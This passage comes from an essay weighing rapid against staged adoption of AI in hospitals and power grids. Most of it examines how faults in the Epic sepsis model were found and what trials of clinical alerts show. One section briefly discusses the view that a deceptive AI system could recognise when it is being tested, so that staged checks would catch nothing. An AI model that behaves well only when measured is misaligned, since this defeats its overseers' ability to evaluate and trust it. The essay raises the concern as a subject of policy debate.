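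The rerun was also a sensible test because engineers already had an answer to compare with the program's. They would usually have time to correct a mistake in a connection study before anyone built the plant. An operator with an overloaded line may have only minutes, and a wrong instruction could leave no time for a second attempt. Success in connection studies is therefore weak evidence that control rooms can safely adopt AI just as quickly. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the Genesis Mission is funding tools for both kinds of work, including real-time support for operators.

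The programme is too young to have shown much. In July, the Department of Energy announced 278 projects across all fields, and their teams were just beginning to develop and demonstrate their methods (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). In one of the grid projects, Arizona State University is building an AI tool to speed up infrastructure planning (ASU News, *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research*, 2026).

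The department still plans to test its tools. It plans to combine utilities' data with its own test facilities, including a critical infrastructure test range in Idaho, to produce "validated, deployable" tools. Engineers at such a site can cause failures that no operator would risk on a live grid. They could find in weeks a weakness that might take years to appear in normal use, provided they think of the right failure to cause.

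### Where the two objections conflict

Emanuel and his co-authors recommend preparing for a future in which capable general-purpose systems make important decisions with less human supervision. The AI Futures Project fears that future, and the two groups disagree even about what counts as evidence that a system can be trusted. Emanuel and his co-authors would trust a system that consistently outperformed doctors, but a long record of good results would not be enough if the system could recognise when people were measuring it.

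In terms of the comparison above, advocates of speed think the benefit b is large and the delay T too long. The AI Futures Project's argument implies that q is close to zero for a deceptive system, and that the harm h could be enormous or impossible to reverse. If q is zero, staged checks save nobody, however long they last. That is a reason to find other evidence before releasing the system, perhaps by examining the model's internals, rather than to release it sooner.

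A person could accept both objections by applying them to different tools. Delay is the more serious concern for a conventional sepsis score, which cannot detect that it is being tested, while deception may matter more for an autonomous assistant. This compromise is hard to maintain because Emanuel and his co-authors expect the greatest benefits from the same general-purpose systems that might deceive their testers.

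Licensing might be a solution. Axios reports that Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel consider the FDA's framework "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems" and want to license such systems somewhat as states license doctors. Doctors practise under supervision for years before they work alone, so this could be a form of slow integration. Wachter and Emanuel agree on licensing even though Wachter expects doctors with AI to provide the best care and thinks AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

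Pressure to move faster also supports the AI Futures Project's claim that careful sectors do not choose their own pace. The Genesis Mission is one source of this pressure, and the courts may become another. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice liability to restrain doctors, but a contributed article in MedCity News (2025) says that patients are already suing over delayed diagnoses, arguing that hospitals failed to use technology that could have found the disease earlier. If such claims succeed, lawyers may start advising hospitals to adopt AI sooner.

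Despite this, the AI Futures Project regards Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75% allies, and both sides favour requirements to report incidents. Advocates of faster adoption also have reason to support these requirements, because good reporting would lead to faults in widely used tools being fixed sooner, making early release less risky.

### The points in dispute

The hospital and grid record can test these views on six points:

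1. Who finds faults, and when? Narayanan and Kapoor expect staff to find most serious faults while a tool has few users. It would count against them if outside researchers found the faults, or if hundreds of sites were already using the tool.
2. What does delay cost? The answer depends on how many people a working tool helps, and on how much of the wait goes into testing rather than into budgets and paperwork.
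3. Does human review work? Whyte wants a doctor in the loop, whereas Emanuel and his co-authors expect the doctor to make a superior system worse. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves have little faith in a person who must approve every action.
4. Are the faults misalignment? If staged adoption has caught only broken data feeds and poor accuracy, its record offers little reassurance about wrong targets, and even less about deception.
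5. How long does detection take? A two-year trial is hard to defend if six months would have revealed the same fault, but a rare fault may need more patients or more winters than any trial includes.
6. Who sets the pace? If doctors and officials adopt general-purpose models without waiting for their institutions, a hospital's or grid operator's careful procedures protect people only from the tools that go through them.

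## How the faults of the Epic sepsis model were found

The Epic Sepsis Model, Narayanan and Kapoor's main example, is also the best-documented case of who finds faults in a hospital tool and when. Researchers have tested it repeatedly on records going back to 2017. Its developer, Epic Systems, also sells the electronic health record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Those hospitals could add the model to their existing software, so it was easy to adopt without much of a trial.

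### Version 1 and its billing-code label

Epic built version 1 from the records of more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. It used penalised logistic regression, an old and fairly simple method. The software multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into the patient's score. The penalty keeps the weights small, which reduces the influence of chance patterns in the training records. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the developers had studied hundreds of possible inputs and kept 50, including vital signs, laboratory results, past hospital visits and medication orders.

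Epic also needed a record of which patients had had sepsis, and it used billing codes. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher then at the University of Michigan, said in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that these codes were unreliable because departments and hospitals bill differently. He also criticised Epic for setting the onset of sepsis at the moment when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. If doctors overlooked a case, it might have no code, and if they treated it late, the records would show a late onset. Epic had therefore trained the model to reproduce doctors' recognition of sepsis, including their delays, while hospitals were buying it to improve on that recognition.

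Wong and colleagues date the release of version 1 to 2018, but University of Colorado Health (UCHealth) licensed it in 2017 and was calculating scores in five hospitals by June of that year. The 2018 date may refer to a more general release.

UCHealth also produced an early outside test. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) compared the model with the hospitals' existing warning score over 8,206 hospital stays. Epic's model did better, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.62. But it reached its alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff first drew blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

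That delay turned out to be the model's main weakness, and it was public by February 2019. Bennett and colleagues treated it mildly, noting that some patients might already have come to the attention of the existing programme and that the model did not run in emergency departments, which could explain part of the delay. One of the nine authors worked for Epic, so the company had reason to know of the result. The test could not expose the billing-code problem, because Bennett and colleagues also used billing codes to decide who had sepsis.

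Few buyers seem to have looked for either fault. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model by mid-2021. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them on their own patients.

### The pause in April 2020

The University of Michigan's hospital first rolled back the model in April 2020, when it paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. This was between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first patient with COVID-19. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the nurses' reports by counting alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared the period three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the period three weeks after it.

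The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so they had 35% fewer patients, and those who remained were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share. But the nurses were right about their workload, because the total number of alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day.

This part of the story supports Narayanan and Kapoor most. Staff noticed a problem within weeks, and the hospital was able to switch the tool off. But what they had noticed was a surge in alerts, which is little evidence of how accurate the tool was, and the 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy either. Staff could count the extra alerts on any shift, but they could not easily see that the developer had trained the model on billing codes or that many of its correct alerts came late.

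Nor was the pause permanent. Michigan was using version 1 for live alerts again before it changed to version 2 in November 2024.

### Michigan's test and Epic's reply

In June 2021 Singh and his colleagues published the test that made the model notorious. They examined 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They used a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, rather than billing codes alone, and counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

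Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 843 of these and missed 1,709, or 67%. It also flagged 6,128 stays without sepsis, so only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Counting all 843 as successes overstates the model's usefulness, because doctors had given most of those patients antibiotics in good time anyway. Only 183 had late or missing antibiotics, and staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

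Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and had ignored the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the two thirds it already missed. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and the choice of threshold does not affect AUROC.

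Epic reasonably counted the 183 patients in the model's favour, since doctors might otherwise have missed them. Finding that many in ten months at one hospital could justify a good deal of nurses' time, provided the nurses kept responding to alerts that were usually wrong.

Epic's best argument was about how sepsis is defined, and Singh accepted that the company's analysis was not wrong on its own definition. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) supports this, citing another team that used billing codes and measured an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. So Epic had probably reported its figures honestly, but they measured something of little use to a doctor. MedCity News (2021) quotes the criticism that the model was "essentially trained to identify which patients will be billed for sepsis".

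According to MedCity News, Epic also cited the UCHealth paper in its defence. That paper used the same billing-code label and had reported the seven-hour delay.

Michigan's result came from one hospital and was unusual in some respects. In 2023, researchers from Michigan and two other universities compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to pick out in someone who is already very ill. A vendor that began a staged rollout in small hospitals with healthier patients could therefore have got misleadingly good results, then sold the model to hospitals where it worked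 badly.

Other outside tests were also discouraging. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested the model in two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024). Wong and colleagues list this study among several that found the model poor at ranking patients by risk and poorly calibrated, meaning its scores did not match how often sepsis followed.

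### How the antibiotics input misled

Version 1 used antibiotics as one of its inputs. An invented case shows how this could make the model look better than it was:

1. At 10:00 a doctor suspects a serious infection and orders a blood culture and antibiotics.
2. The orders go into the electronic record.
3. At 10:20 the software recalculates the patient's score. Patients on antibiotics have sepsis more often than other patients, so the new order raises the score from 4 to 8.
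4. The score is now above the threshold of 6, and the software sends an alert to the staff who are already treating the patient.
5. At 10:55 new laboratory results show organ damage, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis.

A researcher who compares the alert with the formal criteria will count it as a correct warning, 35 minutes early, even though the doctor learned nothing from it. The 55 minutes between the first step and the last are realistic. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that doctors who ordered antibiotics for patients with sepsis did so a median of 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria.

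Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fault differently. They write that in testing the model relied on an antibiotics input that would be unavailable in deployment. The alternative is that the input was available in deployment, but only after doctors already suspected sepsis.

Scores from live use can distinguish between these explanations. If the input was missing, a prescription could not have changed the scores, so discarding those from after treatment began should not particularly affect the model's measured accuracy. If the input was present but late, the model should look accurate over a whole hospital stay but much less accurate once the scores from after treatment began are removed.

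Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. The hospital's software had already produced the model's scores in normal operation, as the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains, so the team only had to retrieve them. They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, using only scores from before a cut-off that they moved earlier each time. The earliest cut-off was the first sign that doctors were acting on a suspicion of sepsis, which could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

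| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. Researchers usually test sepsis models with the middle cut-off. But in 85% of the hospital stays with sepsis, doctors had begun to act before the patient met the criteria, so the middle row still credits the model for many alerts that gave them no new information.

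The results are consistent with the model relying on an input that was available but late, though they are less conclusive about antibiotics in particular. Any model has less information early in a stay, and Kamran and colleagues measured this effect by building a simple comparison model that used no orders or treatments. Its AUROC also fell between the second cut-off and the third, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09. Epic's model fell by 0.15, so perhaps three fifths of its drop came from having less and earlier data, and the rest from its reliance on what doctors had done.

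Blood culture orders were also a clue, because accuracy dropped most when the team removed the scores that came after the first order, leaving an AUROC of 0.53. Kamran and colleagues suggest that the antibiotics input may explain the poor results. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspects more generally that some of the health data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". Even an ordinary laboratory result can reveal that suspicion, since it exists only because somebody ordered the test.

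Another group reached a similar conclusion using records from 2019 and 2020. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the group found that the model was slower than two much simpler scoring methods and seemed to predict sepsis long after clinicians had suspected it and acted.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that the input made the model look more accurate than it was, but probably wrong about why. The reason affects which stage of adoption should have caught the fault. A silent trial is likely to reveal quickly that an input is missing in live use, much as the Toronto hospital found its problem with image files, but an input that arrives late can go unnoticed. If Michigan had run version 1 silently and evaluated it over whole stays, managers would have seen an AUROC of 0.87 and might reasonably have switched it on. Finding the fault required comparing the time of each score with the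 time at which doctors acted.

### Version 2 and its tests

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before Singh and his colleagues published their study, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The study may have influenced the work, but it cannot have started it. Epic said only that it wanted to improve the software. Epic dates the release to August 2022, while Dutta and colleagues give November.

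In version 2, Epic replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis that researchers commonly use. It also replaced the fixed weights with many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by earlier trees, and let hospitals retrain the model on their own records. The model still uses medication records, so whether Epic had fixed the problem depended on how well version 2 worked before doctors acted.

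In February 2026, Wong and colleagues published a study of version 2 of the model, covering 227,091 visits in four health systems. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems when they counted scores up to the onset of sepsis. It was only slightly lower, from 0.80 to 0.90, when they stopped at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. They also ran version 1 silently on the same patients. Its AUROC up to the onset of sepsis ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and was lower than version 2's in every system.

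False alarms remained common, and the formula for PPV shows how far version 2 is from solving the problem. Michigan's figures were a sensitivity of 0.60, a specificity of 0.83 and an incidence of 4.1%:

PPV = (sensitivity × incidence) ÷ [sensitivity × incidence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − incidence)]

PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) ÷ [0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959] = 0.0246 ÷ 0.1876 ≈ 0.13

Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of 60% might be a good balance between catching cases and tiring out staff. With the same sensitivity and incidence, version 2 would need a specificity of about 98% to reach that PPV, which small improvements in the model will not achieve.

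The sensitivity figure also somewhat overstates how well the alert works. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour of evaluation without a blood count, because version 2 cannot score such patients reliably. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those cases are counted as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%. The alert does not help these patients, though doctors may spot many of them without it because they are already very ill when they arrive.

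Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, was more cautious and ran version 2 silently before considering whether to use it. The trial lasted from March to August 2024 and covered academic, community and small rural hospitals. Dutta and colleagues, who published the results in April 2026, trained the model on local records and tested it on 198,494 encounters under three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition that the government uses to judge hospitals' care, and 0.85 under the one it uses for surveillance. The model and patients were the same each time, so the choice of definition alone changed the AUROC by up to 0.09. This lends some support to Epic's complaint in 2021.

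The overall AUROC of 0.89 is high partly because about two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and a model can easily rank most of those people as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model would have flagged 21% of all encounters and caught 82% of the sepsis cases, typically about three and a half hours ahead. Staff would have had to assess nearly nine patients for each one with sepsis. The managers at Mass General Brigham could learn this before any nurse received an alert, whereas Michigan's problems emerged only after nurses complained about their alerts.

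Dutta and colleagues also used Kamran's method to repeat the analysis with only the scores from before treatment. Under Sepsis-3, accuracy did not fall when they cut off the scores at the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they cut them off at the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This drop is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that there was no significant loss of performance before doctors recognised sepsis. Another measure, which is higher when a larger share of alerts are correct, improved at the same cut-off, so the remaining patients may have been a different group. Version 2 seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did, but it may still depend on them to some extent.

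A silent trial at Tufts Medicine raised another problem. Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours after the first one, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden on staff. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) simulated an eight-hour mute and found that it reduced the AUROC for individual predictions from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and the mute then hid the alerts that came closer to the onset. Tufts had not retrained the model on its own patients, so other hospitals might get better results. The fault is in how a hospital might use the model rather than in the model itself, and the researchers could look for it without hiding real alerts from anyone.

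### Slow adoption or access to data

Version 1 spread over several years, but most of the hospitals that bought it do not seem to have put checks between the stages of adoption. The case is therefore weak evidence against carefully staged adoption, but much better evidence that hospitals will not stage adoption carefully just because lives are at stake. Contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, hundreds of hospitals were using the model before anyone showed that it missed two thirds of cases at a major hospital. It took nearly three more years to show that its predictions made before treatment were no better than chance.

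Two teams found the faults by comparing the model's saved scores with patients' records, neither of which they had to get from Epic. UCHealth needed less than five months of records to find the seven-hour delay, and Singh and his colleagues used ten and a half months. Neither team needed the model to be in hundreds of hospitals or to spread slowly. If Epic had installed version 1 everywhere on one day in 2018, Michigan's researchers could have done the same study on the same dates. Slow adoption would not have revealed the problem any sooner, but it would have limited the harm, because installing the model everywhere at once would have exposed far more patients to the fault in the meantime.

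Access to the formula was apparently not enough to expose the model's faults. Epic said that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, and administrators could look up its inputs. Any of them might have noticed medication orders among the inputs and asked whether they came too late. But they could not tell from the list alone how much those orders affected the model's predictions, and a hospital without researchers may have had nobody to find out. Singh concluded that clinical software needs more regulatory oversight, and that hospitals need more open-source models that outsiders can easily test.

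It is a fair point in favour of slow integration that Singh and his colleagues could test the model because their hospital had been running it and saving the scores. Version 1 also gave only advice. Doctors kept looking for sepsis as they had before, so a missed alert left a patient no worse off than having no model, unless staff took the absence of an alert as reassurance. None of these studies measured how many patients the model harmed through false reassurance, unnecessary antibiotics or time taken from other patients.

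Slow adoption also delayed the replacement of version 1. In May 2025, two and a half years after version 2 came out, Epic reported 125 healthcare organisations on version 1 and 78 on version 2. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had version 2, but more than 100 organisations still ran version 1. If those had as many hospitals on average, version 1 was still producing scores in over 750 hospitals. Some may have had good reasons to wait, such as retraining the new model on local records and testing it first, but meanwhile they kept using a model that had done worse than version 2 in every health system where researchers compared the two. Michigan's hospital, whose own researchers had exposed version 1's faults in June 2021, took another three years and five months to replace it.

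## What trials of hospital alerts show about benefit, harm and delay

The tests of the Epic model measured whether its alerts were correct and early. Such alerts help a patient only if they change what staff do and the change does more good than harm. A nurse may already be giving the right treatment, or the alert may lead a doctor to give fluids or antibiotics to a patient they harm. To learn whether alerts help, researchers must compare patients whose doctors saw them with similar patients whose doctors did not, and few have done so. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviews 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in emergency care, only three of which measured anything beyond accuracy.

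### A randomised trial of the Epic model

MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, made this comparison with version 1 of the Epic model, which had done so badly in Michigan. *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021) reports that, to prepare, the hospital ran the model silently in its emergency department for nine months in 2018. The silent alert flagged 89.5% of the patients with suspected infection who went on to die or to spend three days in intensive care. It went off before the first antibiotic 53.6% of the time, so for nearly half the patients it would have come too late to prompt the first dose.

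These figures encouraged the team, but its members wrote, "We don't know if this will work in our setting." They split patients into two groups by the last digit of each patient's internal ID number. For one group, a flag appeared on the department's tracking board and the software notified a pharmacist. For the other, the software recorded the alert without showing it to anyone. The first live alert came roughly 16 months after the silent run began.

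*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 598 patients between August and December 2019. Patients with the visible alert got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Over 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Doctors did not use more antibiotics or fluids overall, which the team had worried might happen.

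Fewer patients also died within 28 days with the alert (6.0% against 9.9%), but the trial was too small to show whether the alert was the reason. If the alert had no effect, a gap at least this wide would appear about 8% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from eight fewer deaths per 100 patients to slightly more deaths.

This model's benefit is surprising because its alerts at Michigan were no better than chance once researchers excluded those that came after doctors had acted. MetroHealth used it only in the emergency department, which may be part of the explanation. The benefit also came partly from the alert speeding up work that doctors had already started. Tarabichi reports that the median time between ordering an antibiotic and giving it fell from 0.7 to 0.4 hours. Better prediction cannot explain that gain, because a doctor who has ordered the drug already suspects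 an infection. Pharmacists could have acted faster because they knew the order was urgent.

An alert can therefore still be useful after a doctor first suspects the problem. The trial tested a model together with a pharmacist, and a much simpler alert might have worked as well with the same pharmacist. Either way, MetroHealth would have misjudged the potential benefit if it had relied on an accuracy test.

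Hospitals that already treat sepsis quickly have less to gain from alerts. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a machine-learning alert in 574 sepsis patients at a Thai hospital. The share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

### How a before-and-after study can mislead

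Most hospitals switch an alert on for everyone and compare later patients with earlier ones instead of randomising, so they can't separate the alert's effect from anything else that changed. Tarabichi gives this as a reason for randomising at MetroHealth. Staff work more carefully when they know they are being watched, and recorded sepsis mortality has tended to fall over the years anyway, perhaps partly because doctors now diagnose milder cases.

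An alert can lower a hospital's sepsis mortality rate without saving anyone, by leading doctors to diagnose more mild cases. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients a month and 12 of them die. With a new alert, doctors diagnose 20 more patients with mild illness, one of whom dies, as would have happened without the alert. Sepsis mortality falls from 12% to 10.8%, or 13 deaths among 120 patients.

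The best-known study of this kind concerns COMPOSER, a neural network that the University of California San Diego introduced in two emergency departments in December 2022. If a patient's records differ too much from those in its training data, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" instead of raising an alarm. Nurses each got fewer than two alerts a month, and in more than half of cases they chose to tell a doctor immediately.

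*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compares 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before the launch of COMPOSER with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. After the launch, 9.5% died in hospital. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER, allowing for the season, long-term trends and how ill the patients were. The difference is 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 3.5 points, and amounts to about 22 fewer deaths in five months.

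More than half of that difference comes from the projection. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The remaining 1.1 points depend on the claim that mortality would otherwise have risen. It might have, because the months after the launch ran from December to April, and mortality is often higher in winter. But the number of sepsis patients rose from about 7.2 a day to 7.9, while deaths among them stayed at about three every four days.

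These figures could mean that COMPOSER saved lives during a hard winter, or that its alerts led doctors to diagnose more mild cases. The median severity of illness was the same in both periods, which favours the first explanation, though a tenth more patients with mild illness might not shift the median much. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues, some of whom had developed the system, accept that their design cannot prove COMPOSER caused the improvement. They also did not measure how false alarms affected patients without sepsis.

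They did find that staff followed the recommended set of sepsis treatments more often, in 53% of cases compared with an expected 48%. This makes a benefit more plausible, but compliance is only a proxy for patients' health. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same emergency departments, in which some of 66 doctors received feedback from a language model on whether they had followed the rules for sepsis care. Compliance was 83% in that group and 70% in the other, but deaths did not differ significantly. The trial had only 301 patients, so it could have missed a real difference in deaths. The largest gain in compliance was on a rule about fluids that depends heavily on how doctors document their care, so better paperwork may account for some of it.

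### Studies of TREWS, Sepsis Watch and automatic calls

The largest study of any AI sepsis alert, published in 2022, examined the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from Johns Hopkins University, which monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. Patients with sepsis were 18.7% less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*.

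All the patients in that comparison had TREWS. The researchers compared patients whose alerts got a quick response with patients whose alerts did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Freethink notes that an alert might go unanswered for three hours because the ward had too few staff, which would endanger the patient with or without TREWS. Confusing symptoms might also lead to both a late response and a worse outcome. The researchers adjusted for as many such factors as they could and described the result as an association.

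Others have described the study less carefully. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, calls it a "trial", although nobody assigned patients to a quick or slow response. Bayesian Health, whose founder Suchi Saria created TREWS, uses the result in its publicity as evidence that acting on its alerts in time saves lives. The result is good evidence that hospitals should answer alerts promptly, but a hospital without TREWS cannot use it to estimate how many lives the system would save there.

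Duke University Hospital was slower and more deliberate with Sepsis Watch, another neural network. A team of clinicians and engineers began designing the workflow for it in 2016, and a six-month pilot followed. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that the system was available more than 99% of the time during the pilot and identified about seven high-risk patients a day. The review also reports that it improved compliance with sepsis treatment rules. But Boussina and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had yet published results on patients' health.

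In 2025, Valan and colleagues tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. Another hospital would want this external validation before buying the tool, but the study again measured accuracy. Although Duke's long preparation may have made Sepsis Watch reliable and easy to use, it did not produce the comparison needed to show whether patients lived longer.

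In a newer approach, software calls for help without waiting for a person to decide. At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, Nahass and colleagues studied software that automatically summoned a rapid response team, the doctors and nurses who rush to patients who are getting worse on ordinary wards. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports more team activations and fewer inpatient deaths. We would expect more activations when software makes the calls. The lower mortality is more interesting, but it is also an association, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed.

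### The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia

The largest randomised trial of a sepsis alert, SCREEN, tested a simple rule with no machine learning. The alert went off when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Arabi and colleagues installed it silently on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, then made it visible on another group of wards every two months. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, resembles an ordinary staged rollout, except that the order of the wards is random.

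Critical Care Reviews reports results for 60,055 patients between October 2019 and July 2021. In-hospital mortality within 90 days was 3.2% with the visible alert and 3.1% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and over time, the alert lowered the risk of death by 15%, with a margin of error of 7% to 23%. By this estimate, a hospital would need to screen 206 patients to prevent one death.

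The raw and adjusted results differ because wards in a stepped-wedge trial always move from no alert to alert, so patients with the alert come later on average, which in this trial meant further into the COVID-19 pandemic. Nearly 12% of the patients with the visible alert had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5% of the others, and more of them had weakened immune systems. Equal raw mortality among sicker patients could well mean that the alert helped. But the benefit appears only after adjustment, and Critical Care Reviews warns that it is sensitive to how the researchers adjusted the results.

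The adjusted results also include harms. With the alert, the odds of an emergency call for a cardiac or respiratory arrest were 24% higher, those of starting dialysis or similar treatment were 20% higher, and those of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use, were 30% higher. Fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure. A reader who accepts the lower mortality cannot easily dismiss the harms, because both findings come from the same wards and similar adjustments.

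SCREEN could detect such harms because it followed every patient on the wards, including those with false alarms. COMPOSER's mortality figure covers only patients with sepsis, who have the most to gain from an alert.

Smaller trials are inconclusive about whether sepsis alerts reduce deaths. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised trials with 3,409 sepsis patients, all from before SCREEN was published. The odds of death were 16% lower with an alert, close to SCREEN's estimate, but the margin of error ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients got antibiotics about five minutes sooner with an alert in the four trials that measured this. The researchers concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend sepsis screening, although international guidelines strongly recommend it.

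### Harm from an accurate kidney alert

The clearest warning against relying on accuracy comes from a trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often overlook. The alert applied the standard definition, a rise in the blood level of a waste product called creatinine, so nearly every alert was correct. A developer testing it on old records would have found almost no errors.

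In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (2021), Wilson, Martin and colleagues randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. Doctors of patients in the alert group saw a pop-up with suggested tests, while the other patients got usual care. The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. It occurred in 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

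Doctors who received the alert ordered urine tests and intravenous fluids more often, according to NEJM Journal Watch. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients whose doctors received the alert died, compared with 8.6% of other patients, Physician's Weekly reports. If the alert caused the whole difference, it led to about seven additional deaths per 100 patients in the alert group at those hospitals.

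Chance may explain some of that gap. When researchers divide a trial into smaller groups, they will sometimes find a large difference in one group even if the treatment does nothing. This trial found no harm overall. It is also not known how the alert would have killed people. Wilson suggested that doctors might have given too much fluid or become distracted, but told Medical Xpress, "We don't have one clear culprit" (*Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks*, 2021). Still, a hospital whose own death rate nearly doubled in a randomised comparison would be reckless to leave the alert on while it waited for an explanation.

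Later studies did not find that kidney alerts save lives. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths. Patients with alerts were less likely to have their kidney injury worsen, but more likely to have dialysis. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with a package of recommended care in a randomised trial of 2,208 patients in China. Doctors diagnosed and treated more kidney injury when they received the alert, but their patients did no better than those without it.

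A silent trial could not have revealed the possible harm at Yale, because any harm came from what doctors did after seeing the alert. An ordinary staged rollout might have missed it too. Many patients with kidney injury die whatever doctors do, and staff would have had to notice that 16 in every 100 were dying instead of nine. If Yale had switched the alert on everywhere at once, it would have had no patients without the alert for comparison.

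This supports only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case for gradual adoption. Limited use revealed a danger that testing on old records could not have found, but only because the researchers randomised. A hospital that extended the same alert one ward at a time over five years, without a comparison group, could have taken longer and learned less. Wilson told Medical Xpress that most organisations "wouldn't systematically test these things".

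### Whether any good sepsis tools exist

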